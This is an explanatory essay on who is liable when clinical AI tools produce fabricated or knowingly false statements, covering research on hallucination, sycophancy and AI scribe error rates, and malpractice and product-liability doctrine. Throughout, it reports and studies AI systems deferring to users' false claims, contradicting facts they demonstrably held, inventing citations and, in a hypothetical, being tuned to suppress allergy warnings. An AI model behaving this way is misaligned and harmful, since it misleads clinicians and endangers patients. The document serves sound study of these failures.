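# Liability for fabricated and knowingly false AI outputs in clinical care

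## What is the difference between a fabricated and a knowingly false AI output?

Hospitals and clinics use AI systems built on large language models (programs that generate text) for a growing share of their paperwork and some of their decisions. AI scribes turn recorded consultations into clinical notes, and clinical decision support software gives clinicians information or recommendations about a particular patient. Both sometimes produce false statements, and a false statement in a medical record can lead to someone being injured. Courts and regulators then have to decide who pays and on what legal ground.

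A fabricated output is plausible text that a model generates in place of information it lacks. Many writers call this a confabulation or a hallucination. If the model has the information but gets it wrong, the output is an ordinary error. A knowing falsehood is a statement that the model itself represents as false when it makes it, whatever the reason. Deception is a knowing falsehood, an omission or a slanted truth chosen because it will mislead somebody. Doctors who guess, misread a chart or lie are in quite different legal positions, but it is much less clear whether the same distinctions apply to software.

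### One line in a summary, four versions

A patient comes to hospital with an infection. An AI assistant summarises the patient's record and includes the line "no known drug allergies". The doctor prescribes amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, and the patient has a severe allergic reaction. The assistant could have come to write that line in four ways.

- Version A: the allergy data was missing from the record that the model received, and the model filled the gap.
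- Version B: the record listed a penicillin allergy, and the model overlooked it.
- Version C: the record listed the allergy and the model registered it, but the doctor had signalled that none was expected, and the model wrote what the doctor expected.
- Version D: the record listed the allergy, but the vendor that developed the product had tuned it to suppress allergy warnings.

At least on the facts as given, A is a fabrication, B is an ordinary error and C is a knowing falsehood. D is harder to classify because someone at the vendor acted with a purpose but had never heard of this patient. Whether D is deception depends on the vendor's motive. A vendor that wanted to spare doctors trivial alerts is in a different position from one that wanted to hide a fault in its product.

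The doctor reads the same words each time. So would a jury, if the summary were the only exhibit.

### How a model fills a gap

A language model predicts text by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* describes two stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection of existing writing. In fine-tuning, it learns to follow instructions, typically with human ratings of its answers. Because picking a token usually involves some chance, the same question can produce different answers, and Roustan and Bastardot (2025) warn doctors in *The Clinicians’ Guide to Large Language Models* that the content may vary considerably.

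Pre-training rewards plausible text, which is not always true. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that when a model has no answer, the most likely continuation is still a fluent, confident-sounding sentence.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, proved that a pre-trained model will make errors even if all its training data is correct. Their proof relates the model's writing to a test in which it sorts texts, half of them valid and half random errors. A text counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. The error rate in what the model writes is at least about twice its error rate in this test. (The exact bound subtracts two terms, which are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated.) A model sorts spelling well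 because spelling has patterns, but birthdays have none. In a simplified setting, the share of false answers about such patternless facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If a fifth of birthdays appear once, the pre-trained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. It will rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear many times in the training data.

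A patient's allergies are an especially difficult case for a model. Training data will not normally contain them and no pattern predicts them reliably, so the patient's record is the only place to find them. If the record is blank, the most likely text after "Allergies:" is probably "none", because that is what most records have there. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) includes a test for this kind of failure, in which a model supplies a value that is missing from the document it was given.

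Fine-tuning could teach a model to write "allergy status not recorded" instead, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the industry's scoring habits discourage this. Most popular benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one or "I don't know", so a model scores best by always guessing. If a wrong answer instead loses *L* points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *L*/(1 + *L*). With *L* at three, for example, the model should guess only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. On a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly everything and got over three quarters wrong, yet its accuracy was slightly higher than that of the newer GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. *L* should be very large when the question is whether a patient has an unrecorded penicillin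 allergy, but general-knowledge benchmarks typically set it at zero.

Fabrication is therefore foreseeable. A developer can know in advance that some lines in its AI's summaries will be wrong, and roughly which kinds are likely to be, even though it cannot predict the specific lines.

### Wrong with the answer on the page

Version B needs a different explanation, because the allergy was in the text the model received. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier version of the same work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten independent trials it answered "2" or "3", even though the prompt contained everything needed for the right answer.

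Researchers often group such mistakes with fabrications, and those who separate them disagree about how to do it. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used "confabulation" only for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib would sometimes name the right variant of a protein and sometimes the wrong one, given identical instructions. They distinguished confabulations from errors learned from bad data, systematic failures of reasoning, and cases where a model "lies" in pursuit of a reward.

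In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) classify a model's mistakes by questioning it repeatedly. If any change to the wording, the instructions or the way the software picks words produces the correct answer, they conclude that the model had access to the knowledge and call the mistake a "semantic illusion". If no change produces it and the model never expresses uncertainty, they call the mistake a confabulation. By that rule, the sotorasib answers are not confabulations, because the correct one appears on some runs. The two papers use the word differently even though Yarin Gal co-wrote both, so a lawyer who finds "confabulation" in an expert's report should ask which meaning the expert intended.

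The repeated-questioning test separates version A from version B. If someone asks the assistant in ten different ways what the patient is allergic to, penicillin should come up at least once in B but not in A, barring a lucky guess. Kim and colleagues found that about ten rewordings are enough for the labels to stabilize. One correct answer shows that the information was accessible, but a run of wrong answers doesn't show that it was inaccessible, because another wording might still work. The test also can't distinguish B from C, because the allergy would come up in both.

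### Having the answer and writing something else

A text predictor can write the opposite of a fact stored in it from training or present in the prompt, because that fact is only one influence on the next word. The instruction and whatever the user seems to expect also influence it.

*When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) shows that models can produce false text even when they have the information to correct it. The researchers took 50 drugs that have both a generic and a brand name, and first confirmed that five models could match such names almost perfectly. They then asked the models for text that treated the two names as different drugs, along the lines of an explanation of why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol. Three OpenAI models of the GPT-4 generation complied with all 50 requests, and Meta's Llama3-8B complied with 47. Llama3-70B refused most often, but still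 refused fewer than half. When the researchers told the models that they could refuse and should first recall the facts, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused 47 of the 50 requests and correctly explained that the two names meant one drug, so the knowledge had been available when they complied. The models are now old and the percentages are weak evidence about current products, but the experiment is still good evidence that models can behave this way.

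*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "knowing falsehood" for a statement that the model believes to be false. The definition deliberately leaves out intent, and it excludes misleading truths. The paper divides knowing falsehoods by the evidence needed to detect them. A contextual falsehood can be detected from the transcript because it contradicts material given to the model. Detecting an introspective falsehood requires further evidence about the particular model. For example, two models can deny having a certain hidden goal in the same words, when one is being honest and the other is lying.

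Version C is contextual because the chart is in the prompt, but version B looks the same in the transcript. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept clear evidence in the context as enough to establish what the model believes, so an overlooked allergy would also count as a knowing falsehood. That rule is a sensible shortcut for training a detector, but it doesn't help a court tell an oversight from a lie, because it assumes the model didn't overlook the evidence.

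### Purpose, and the taxonomy of Shi and colleagues

*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most complete attempt to classify all these failures together. Its central example is a model that tells a user there is strong clinical evidence that a supplement treats anxiety. Three processes could produce this claim. The model may lack accurate information and generate a plausible completion. It may have access to mixed or negative evidence but agree with what the user seems to believe, because training rewarded agreement. Or it may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, and present the supplement favorably to achieve it.

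They sort such outputs along three dimensions, the first of which is goal-directedness. The low end is "behavioral" deception, where a misleading output is a side effect of training. The high end is "strategic" deception, a label they apply only with evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents misleading the recipient as a way to advance it, and selected the output on that basis. Their general definition of deception covers any output that systematically produces false beliefs, so it includes hallucination. Only the strategic kind fits the narrower definition of deception as a falsehood with a purpose.

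The second dimension is the object, meaning what the output misrepresents. There are seven, and each has an easy clinical counterpart.

| Object | A clinical illustration |
|---|---|
| Claims about the world | "No known drug allergies" |
| The model's own certainty | A firm diagnosis on thin evidence |
| Its reasoning | An explanation that played no part in the recommendation |
| Its sources | A guideline that does not exist |
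| Its capabilities | A claim to have checked the pharmacy system, with no access to it |
| Future commitments (strategic only) | A promise to flag new results, with no intention of doing so |
| Stated objectives (strategic only) | A claim to put safety first while pursuing something else |

The third dimension is the mechanism. Fabrication means producing false content, omission means leaving out something relevant, and pragmatic distortion means saying something technically true that misleads. "Fabrication" here describes the sentence rather than the state of the model, so it includes deliberate lies. The vendor in version D could have used any of the three. Its product might write "no known drug allergies", drop the allergy line, or write "no allergies reported at this visit", which may be true only because nobody asked the patient. Shi and colleagues found that all 50 benchmarks they examined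 test fabrication, but only 18% test omission and only three address pragmatic distortion. A developer could therefore report excellent scores for a product that omits relevant information.

Two points in this scheme matter for liability. First, whether an output is behavioral or strategic depends on the best-supported explanation of how it arose, rather than on the output itself, and a single sentence can fit both explanations. Second, knowledge can exist without purpose. In the second supplement story, the model has the evidence but pursues no goal, so its output counts as "behavioral", which sounds harmless, even though it may be a knowing falsehood. A legal rule based on the software's knowledge would sort these cases differently from one based on its purpose.

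### Sycophancy, the disputed case

That second story is an example of sycophancy, a trained tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) sets three conditions for it: the user gives a cue, the response moves towards the cue, and the quality of the information suffers. Version C meets all three. The conditions don't settle whether the model still represents the truth when it agrees.

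Many researchers settle this by how they collect their data. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts only questions that the model gets right under a neutral prompt. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) similarly records the model's own answer first, then collects cases where the model contradicts it to match the user's. Measured this way, sycophancy looks like knowing falsehood. But a neutral prompt shows what the model would have written without the cue, which is not quite the same as what it represents after receiving the cue.

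Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, think the usual explanation of sycophancy overstates the role of pleasing the user. They took exam questions that four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic had answered correctly and added a claim in favour of a wrong option. The claim influenced the models far more when it came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user. Whether the user or only a private grader would see the answer made little difference, which is hard to reconcile with approval-seeking. In two smaller open models, they then switched off 1,000 internal weights that supported sycophancy. The models deferred less to users, but they also accepted fewer correct statements from reliable sources. On this account, the model revises its answer in light of new information, as it should, but gives the user's word more weight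 than it deserves.

If that is right, version C is closer to version B. The model weighed a doctor's hint against a chart badly, and may never have represented its own sentence as false. The evidence does not fully support this reading, though. An unsupported claim still influenced the models more when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, and Shapira and colleagues concede that they cannot directly establish what a model "thinks". When a user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer tended to side with the source. A model that follows a doctor's hint over a plain entry in the chart therefore fits their account less well.

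Claude Opus 5 accepted the user's suggestion on 21% of questions and a credible source's suggestion on 27%, while Claude Sonnet 5 accepted them on 78% and 98%. Half of the suggestions were correct, so a developer that trains its hospital assistant not to defer may end up with one that ignores a doctor who correctly says that the patient mentioned an allergy this morning. Models also differ in how they represent sycophancy internally. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared agreement on matters of fact with agreement on matters of opinion, and found fairly unified representations in one of Google's Gemma models and more distinct ones in a Llama model. An expert who has studied sycophancy in one model may therefore be able to tell a court little about another.

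### Who could be liable, and on what grounds

Nobody can sue the model, because it is not a legal person in the United States or the European Union. The possible defendants are the clinician who relied on the output, the deployer (the hospital, practice or company that put the system into use) and the developer (the company that built or supplied it). Kozlakidis, Wootton and Mayrhofer (2026), in *Through the looking glass*, say these three share ethical responsibility for medical hallucinations with publishers and regulators. They argue that users cannot check every claim and that developers cannot disclaim all liability. That seems right as ethics, but it does not settle how a judge should divide liability, for which the law has three main standards.

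To prove negligence, an injured patient has to show that the defendant owed a duty to take reasonable care, fell short of it and thereby caused the injury. Medical malpractice is mostly negligence by professionals, judged against the standard of care, which is what a reasonably competent clinician would have done in the circumstances. The doctor in the allergy case did not know that the summary was false, but that alone is no defence. A court would ask whether a competent doctor would have opened the chart or questioned the patient before prescribing a penicillin. A developer can also be negligent, and so can a hospital, for instance if it installed the assistant without testing it on incomplete records.

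Under strict liability, a company that sells a defective product must pay for the injuries the defect causes, even if its engineers were careful. The dispute is then about whether the product was defective. American courts distinguish flaws in a single item, inadequate warnings, and design defects, which affect the whole product line. Claimants often show a design defect by pointing to a safer feasible design, so reasonableness still matters a good deal. Under European law, a product is defective if it does not offer the safety that people are entitled to expect. An assistant that fills a blank field with "no known drug allergies", when it could have written "not recorded", is an obvious target for a strict liability claim if the court treats software as a product.

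Scienter, from the Latin for "knowingly", is the knowledge or intent that some claims require. In fraud, the standard example, the claimant has to show that the defendant made a false statement, knew it was false or did not care whether it was true, and meant someone to rely on it. Carelessness is not enough. A model's knowing falsehood is not enough on its own either, because the knowledge has to belong to a person or a company. Attribution is the legal term for treating what an agent or system knew or did as the knowledge or conduct of whoever stands behind it. In version C, only the model registered the allergy, so without attribution there may be no scienter. In version D, people at the vendor knew what they had done to the product before the patient reached the hospital.

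## How often do clinical AI systems produce each kind of falsehood?

Published studies give rates for fabrications, ordinary errors and omissions in clinical notes, and for sycophancy in simulated conversations. They give no rate for knowing falsehoods in real care or for deception, mainly because clinical studies usually compare what the AI wrote with what it should have written, which doesn't show why the two differ. The closest substitutes come from a few experiments on benchmark questions and artificial requests, where researchers had separate reasons to think the model had the right answer.

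### Notes written by AI scribes

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the most useful figures from real consultations. At the University of California, Davis, 31 physicians tried an AI scribe in July and August 2024 and checked 356 of the 7,545 draft notes, usually on the day of the visit. They found omissions in 18% of the checked notes, hallucinations in 11.5% and "accidental inclusions" in 9.3%. The last two categories roughly correspond to fabrication and ordinary error. A hallucination meant inaccurate information that nobody had discussed. An accidental inclusion meant something from the conversation that the scribe had misattributed or wrongly put in, such as a spouse's anxiety medication recorded as the patient's.

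Nineteen of the notes (5.3%) contained an error that the physician thought could cause serious harm if uncorrected. One draft wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes. Physicians typically changed 9% of the scribe's words. Of the notes with editing data, they left 15% exactly as drafted. They found nothing wrong with about two-thirds of the notes they checked, so leaving a draft unchanged may not have been careless. The physicians were volunteers who rated notes of their own visits, and most rated fewer than the 20 requested, so the percentages are approximate even for the 2024 product.

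The most widely reported figures are worse, but they measure the share of products that made each error. Supply Ontario, the Canadian province's purchasing agency, gave every vendor the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals compared the resulting notes with the recordings. According to the Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), nine of the 20 approved scribes (45%) fabricated content and 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one test. Some notes included "no masses found" when nobody in the recording had mentioned masses. A scribe that fabricated content in one of its two notes counts the same in the 45% as one that did so in both. Vendors also produced the notes unobserved and could have submitted the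 best of several attempts, which would make the scribes look more accurate than they are.

People disagree about how old these systems were. The consultant Will Falk called them "2024-era scribes" (Canadian Healthcare Technology, 2026), while the C.D. Howe Institute (2026) described the findings as applying to tools in use through summer 2025. The tests fed into a purchasing arrangement that began in April 2025, so Falk is probably closer to right. Either way, the figures are weak evidence about scribes on sale at the end of 2026.

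*Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a February 2026 study of simulated medication histories, reports a smaller error rate. The scribe got 46 of 2,160 data points wrong, or 2%. One error recorded a prawn allergy as "nil known", almost exactly the mistake in the amoxicillin case. The source material included the allergy, but the error count can't show whether the system missed it or registered it and wrote something else.

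An AI scribe can also write something false by accurately recording another person's mistake. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, from July 2026, tested two products on simulated consultations in which an interpreter made 20 mistakes. One product included 11 of the mistakes in its notes, and the other included 12. An auditor who compared those notes with the patient's own words would count these mistakes as AI errors.

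These rates use different units (notes, products and data points), so they can't be used to rank the scribes. Definitions also vary. *Beyond human ears*, a 2025 review of the risks, cites hallucination rates of around 1–3% but warns that some studies count only factual inaccuracies while others also count omissions. Clinicians' own notes contain mistakes too. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of AI and clinician notes and found that the AI notes scored slightly lower for accuracy (4.67 against 4.83 out of 5) but higher overall.

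None of this work establishes why a given sentence was false. A practical reason, given in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, is that the underlying models are proprietary, so outside evaluators have to rely on the output.

### False details in records and questions

The rate of fabricated findings in summaries of existing records is harder to estimate. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) reports one of the closer tests, which put questions about ten patient records to 20 model configurations under five levels of pressure. At the strongest level, the question attributed a false claim to a clinician mentioned in the record. Smaller models generally failed more often as the pressure rose, and even GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 occasionally failed. Ten records are too few for a dependable rate. The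 test also measured answers to leading questions, whereas a hospital would want to know how often an ordinary summary contains an invented finding.

The evidence is better on false details that a patient supplies. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,391 cases adapted from medical exam questions and case reports. Each model ranked the five most likely diagnoses. Another language model, playing the patient, then insisted over three turns on having some other condition, without adding any symptoms. In one version, the researchers invented the condition, giving it a name such as "Vorliera syndrome" and checking that the name didn't match any known medical concept.

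Google's Gemma-3-27B, a 2025 model, ranked the invented disease first in 50% of conversations, and a version with extra medical training did so in 26%. Among current models, GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 2.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 in none. At least in this test, the newer models almost never accepted the crudest planted falsehoods.

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna do less well when the patient's suggestion is plausible. When the patient named a real but incorrect diagnosis close to the right one, they adopted it in 10.7% and 15.7% of conversations, respectively. The average for all nine models was 32.1%.

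Those figures are not rates of knowing falsehood, because a model that drops its first guess may never have had the correct answer. Many of the cases were hard. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, had named the correct diagnosis in only about half of the cases in the more difficult source collection. The models also seem to have had little confidence in some of their first answers, since a patient who expressed mild doubt without naming any disease changed the leading diagnosis more often than most of the patients who did name one.

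### When the model had the correct answer

Chen and colleagues designed their drug-name experiment around this problem. They asked models to write a persuasive letter telling people that a brand-name drug had new side effects and that they should take the generic version instead. The letter's claim is implausible but not impossible, because a brand and its generic can differ in inactive ingredients. Most of the models, which date from 2023 and 2024, nearly always complied.

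The claim that these models had the information needed to avoid these falsehoods rests mainly on the name-matching test, which the same group had run in an earlier study. A retraining experiment also supports it. The researchers trained GPT-4o-mini on 300 examples of refusing such requests, then tested it on cancer drugs not in the examples. Its refusal rate rose from 12% to 100%, and it gave the correct reason in 79 of 100 cases. Training on other drugs could hardly have taught it which cancer drug names referred to the same drug, so it must have had most of that information already.

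This is good evidence that the information was stored in the model, but weaker evidence about what the model represented while writing the letter, because the matching test was separate. A person who knows that acetaminophen is Tylenol might still write a silly letter on request without stopping to think. A letter written on request is also not quite the same as an answer the model offers as true.

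*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) tested models when the correct answer was already in the conversation. The researchers asked five open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) 500 consumer health questions and kept only the trials in which the first answer was correct. The user then challenged that answer with a claim that a physician had confirmed was false. In about half of the trials, the model's instructions also contained the verified answer. The experiment included 1.2 million trials, counting repetitions and variations.

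The table gives the share of correct first answers that each model replaced with the user's false claim. The models date from 2024 and 2025.

| Model | Verified answer not supplied | Verified answer supplied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.60% | 0.25% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 3.45% | 2.02% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 9.16% | 8.20% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.78% | 9.17% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B | 16.72% | 11.96% |
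| All five | 7.80% | 6.30% |

The right-hand column is probably the best available estimate of how often a model contradicts a medical fact it demonstrably had. The model had just stated the correct answer and still had the verified text in its context, so a simple oversight is much less likely than in version B of the allergy case. Models endorsed the false claim in 9.0% of these challenges when the user claimed to be a physician, compared with 5.1% when the user was a layperson. The higher rate is a concern for hospital software because its users are physicians.

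But a model can also accept a false claim because it has revised its earlier answer. The researchers sorted each sentence of two models' written reasoning by topic. In follow-up challenges where more than 40% of the sentences re-examined the model's earlier answer, the model accepted the false claim about 77% of the time. With little re-examination, it did so less than 2% of the time. On its face, this looks more like lost confidence than hiding a known fact, and it fits Shapira and colleagues' argument that sycophancy is a kind of badly weighted updating. However, Ping and colleagues warn that written reasoning may not reflect how a model actually reached its answer. *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026) similarly reports that reasoning models' traces can rationalize a user's incorrect suggestion.

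In *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough*, Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues (2026) showed four small open models a medical scan and asked a yes-or-no question about it. When a model answered correctly, a scripted user insisted on the opposite for up to ten turns, sometimes attaching a crude fake prescription with the wrong answer on it. Models that were not warned that documents might be fake abandoned 80.1% of their correct answers.

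Some models rejected the forged prescription and adopted its answer in the same reply. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did this in 116 of the 715 conversations in which it switched answers after seeing the prescription. When the instructions disclosed that all documents were synthetic, Qwen3-VL-8B switched less often, but 220 of its 343 switches took this form. In one reply, it answered that the kidneys were not both visible, then called the prescription's diagnosis fictional and wrote that the scan "clearly shows both kidneys".

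A reader can find the falsehood in that reply without special equipment, so it is a very clear contextual falsehood. It is less clearly a knowing one. The model wrote "No" before its explanation, so it may have represented the truth only after giving the wrong answer. The reply also did not conceal the contradiction, which a radiologist would notice at once. The models had at most eight billion parameters, probably far fewer than the largest current systems, so the rates should not be assumed to apply to those systems.

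Some studies of medical sycophancy measure poor decisions, such as ordering an unnecessary scan, rather than false statements. *SycoEval-EM* (2026), for example, recorded how often models playing emergency doctors gave in to patients who asked for care they didn't need, which a model can do without saying anything untrue. The rate was 46.7% for GPT-5-mini, 17.3% for GPT-5 and zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5, all models from 2025.

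### Wrong advice to the public

Two studies from February 2026 dominate the discussion of medical chatbots. Both measure wrong advice, not its cause.

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool the month after its launch. They wrote 60 case descriptions and varied each in 16 ways, for example by changing the patient's race or adding a relative who played down the symptoms. The tool had to choose one of four levels of urgency. It under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, recommending a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours when the patient should have gone to an emergency department.

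ChatGPT Health under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (52%), but all 64 came from four descriptions of two conditions, worsening asthma and a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. In a supplementary test of strokes, severe allergic reactions and two other textbook emergencies, the tool under-triaged none of the cases in 128 responses. It would therefore be wrong to say that ChatGPT Health misses half of all emergencies.

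In its explanations of the asthma case, the tool noted that the patient's carbon dioxide was slightly raised and called this an early sign of poor ventilation, but then discounted it, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences. It identified the important fact but drew the wrong conclusion. Nothing in the study suggests that the tool internally represented the case as an emergency while advising the patient to wait.

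In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) reran the descriptions on six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On the four emergency descriptions, the models under-triaged in 17% of responses with the original exam-style prompt. When the same cases were written in a patient's words, the models under-triaged in 50% of responses if they could answer freely and 21% if they had to answer with a single letter. Every free-text failure was a recommendation to see a doctor the same day, which the scoring placed in the 24-to-48-hour category. The researchers did not test ChatGPT Health itself, so they haven't refuted the original result, but a rate that changes this much with the answer format is a poor basis for a general claim about safety.

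The Oxford study shows that errors may arise partly from the conversation between user and model. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to work through medical scenarios with one of three 2024 models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, as a control group, with whatever they would normally use at home. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the models did so in less than 34.5% and less than 44.2% of cases, no better than the control group.

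In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read, users left out important information in their first message. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but users often left it out of their final answer. Someone who looked only at those final answers would blame the AI for many mistakes it hadn't made.

### Injuries and incident reports

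No published account appears to have traced a patient's injury to a knowing falsehood. The closest case is the death of Joe Riley, an elderly man with leukemia, which Manoranjan and colleagues retell from a 2026 press report. In 2025 an AI convinced him that he had a rare complication and that his oncologist's treatment would make it worse. It also misdescribed a study it cited. Two of that study's authors, both doctors, contradicted the AI, but Riley kept refusing treatment until it was too late.

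Manoranjan and colleagues present this as sycophancy, and it may well have been, but their account contains no evidence about what the model represented. It could have fabricated its description of the study, misread the text, or represented the finding correctly but written something more agreeable. Riley was also consulting the AI himself, so the case provides little evidence about software that a hospital has chosen and a clinician supervises.

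Researchers who followed patients under supervised use have found little sign of harm. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a randomized trial in 16 Kenyan facilities, enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI assistance and 2.0% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. The investigators judged no serious adverse event to be related to the AI. However, a trial of this size could miss rare injuries, and the investigators did not set out to count false statements.

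Adverse-event databases are poorly suited to sorting those rare injuries by cause. Xu (2026) writes in *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* that MAUDE, the US Food and Drug Administration's database of medical device reports, contains a growing number of entries about AI-assisted decision support. A MAUDE entry typically describes the event and the suspected device problem, but it does not prove that the device caused the harm. Xu's central example, in which a model invents guideline language to justify too high a dose of a blood thinner, is an acknowledged composite, not a documented injury.

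The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, runs an AI incident monitor with similar limits. Its entry *Ontario Medical AI Scribes Found to Produce Dangerous Errors and Hallucinations* (2026) groups inaccurate, incomplete and fabricated notes together and justifies the listing by the tools' effect on patient care, although the recordings behind the finding were simulated. A clinician who reports a false line in a real note can usually say what was wrong with it. To tell whether it was a fabrication or an oversight, the clinician would need at least the exact material the model received. Identifying a knowing falsehood would usually also require evidence about the model.

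## Does it matter in a malpractice case why the AI was wrong?

The patient who reacted to amoxicillin can sue the doctor without knowing whether the assistant fabricated the allergy line, overlooked the entry in the record or wrote what the doctor seemed to expect. *Malpractice Risks Associated with AI Generated Clinical Notes*, from the University of Washington technology law journal WJLTA, lists duty, breach, causation and damage as the elements of a malpractice claim.

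Duty and damage are hardly in doubt here, since the doctor was treating the patient and a severe allergic reaction is plainly an injury. The dispute will be about breach and causation. Breach depends on whether a reasonably competent doctor would have prescribed a penicillin based on that one line. Causation depends on whether the check the doctor skipped would have prevented the reaction. Both questions concern what the doctor did with the information available at the time. The doctor couldn't see the model's internal state, so it can hardly affect how careful the prescription was.

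Mello and Guha write in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (2024) that a patient who sues a doctor must show that it was unreasonable for the doctor to follow or depart from the software's output. In an earlier article, *ChatGPT and Physicians' Malpractice Risk*, they noted that lawyers usually tell doctors to use language models to "augment, not replace" their judgment, and thought doctors might fairly find this unhelpful because no competent doctor would follow the output blindly anyway.

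The lawyers' advice is easier to apply to a statement of fact than to a recommendation. A doctor can check "no known drug allergies" against the chart or by asking the patient. A recommended treatment can't be checked that way, so courts compare it with ordinary practice. Under existing doctrine, a doctor who follows an AI's advice to give nonstandard treatment is probably liable if it harms the patient, while one who gives standard treatment probably isn't, even if the AI correctly advised something else.

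### What courts have decided

Mello and Guha reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI or other software, inside and outside health care. The decision closest to the allergy case is *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems* (2023). A heart-screening program wrongly cleared a young adult whose relatives had congenital heart defects. The physicians relied on that result, and the patient died weeks later. The court let the claim against the physicians go to trial on the allegation that they should have scrutinized the result or reached the right answer themselves. That allegation is about whether the physicians checked properly, so it doesn't depend on why the program was wrong.

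The cause of an error matters more when the patient blames the software. Mello and Guha found that these claims tend to fail unless the patient can identify a specific design flaw and show how it caused the error. Patients face this problem mainly in claims against developers. Mello and Guha also found that courts don't seem to distinguish AI from traditional software, so decisions about older programs are a reasonable but not conclusive guide to how a court would treat a doctor who relied on a language model.

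No malpractice ruling or publicly reported malpractice claim from 2025 or 2026 appears to be based on a clinician's reliance on a generative tool's false output. In September, Brady (2026) reported in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* that there were no public malpractice cases tied to AI scribes. Bill Satterwhite, a physician and lawyer, told Brady that this "doesn't mean there are zero". Most malpractice claims settle privately, and the rest can take years to reach a verdict.

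Patients and families have sued developers instead. In *Winters v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in July 2026, a pastor blames ChatGPT's medical advice for nearly killing him, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. The law firm ArentFox Schiff describes the suit in *AI in Health Care* as a first test of product liability and related theories against a chatbot's design. In October, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued over a schedule for tapering her anti-seizure medication that ChatGPT allegedly designed, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. In both complaints, the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of in effect practicing medicine without a license. Neither case tests the standard of care for a doctor who uses such a tool.

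### Could the doctor have caught the error?

The kind of error can still matter indirectly, because some errors are easier to catch than others. Mello and Guha list the chance of catching an error before it causes harm as one of the four main factors in liability risk. They say that chance depends partly on how much time people have and how much of the tool's workings they can see.

A fabricated citation is easy to catch, because anyone who looks for the source will find that it doesn't exist. The error in Xu's composite case is even easier to catch. The patient is 82, weighs 58 kg and has a creatinine level (a measure of kidney function) of 1.7 mg/dL. The prescribing information for the blood thinner apixaban recommends half the usual dose for patients who meet at least two of three criteria, which are being at least 80, weighing 60 kg or less, and having a creatinine level of at least 1.5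 mg/dL. This patient meets all three. The model extracted the figures correctly but recommended the full dose, quoting guideline language that doesn't exist. A doctor could have caught the mistake by looking up the dose, without searching for the guideline.

Xu concludes that current doctrine puts primary liability on the doctor for failing to verify the citation, but considers this incomplete because fluent text with invented evidence is so persuasive. Xu proposes a test, which is not existing law, that would shift part of the liability to the developer if the output was false and could cause material harm, it came with fabricated support, and the clinician could not feasibly have checked it. Xu calls such an output a "clinically deceptive hallucination", although the test does not require the model to have internally represented it as false. The doctor's share of liability would still depend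 on what the doctor could have checked.

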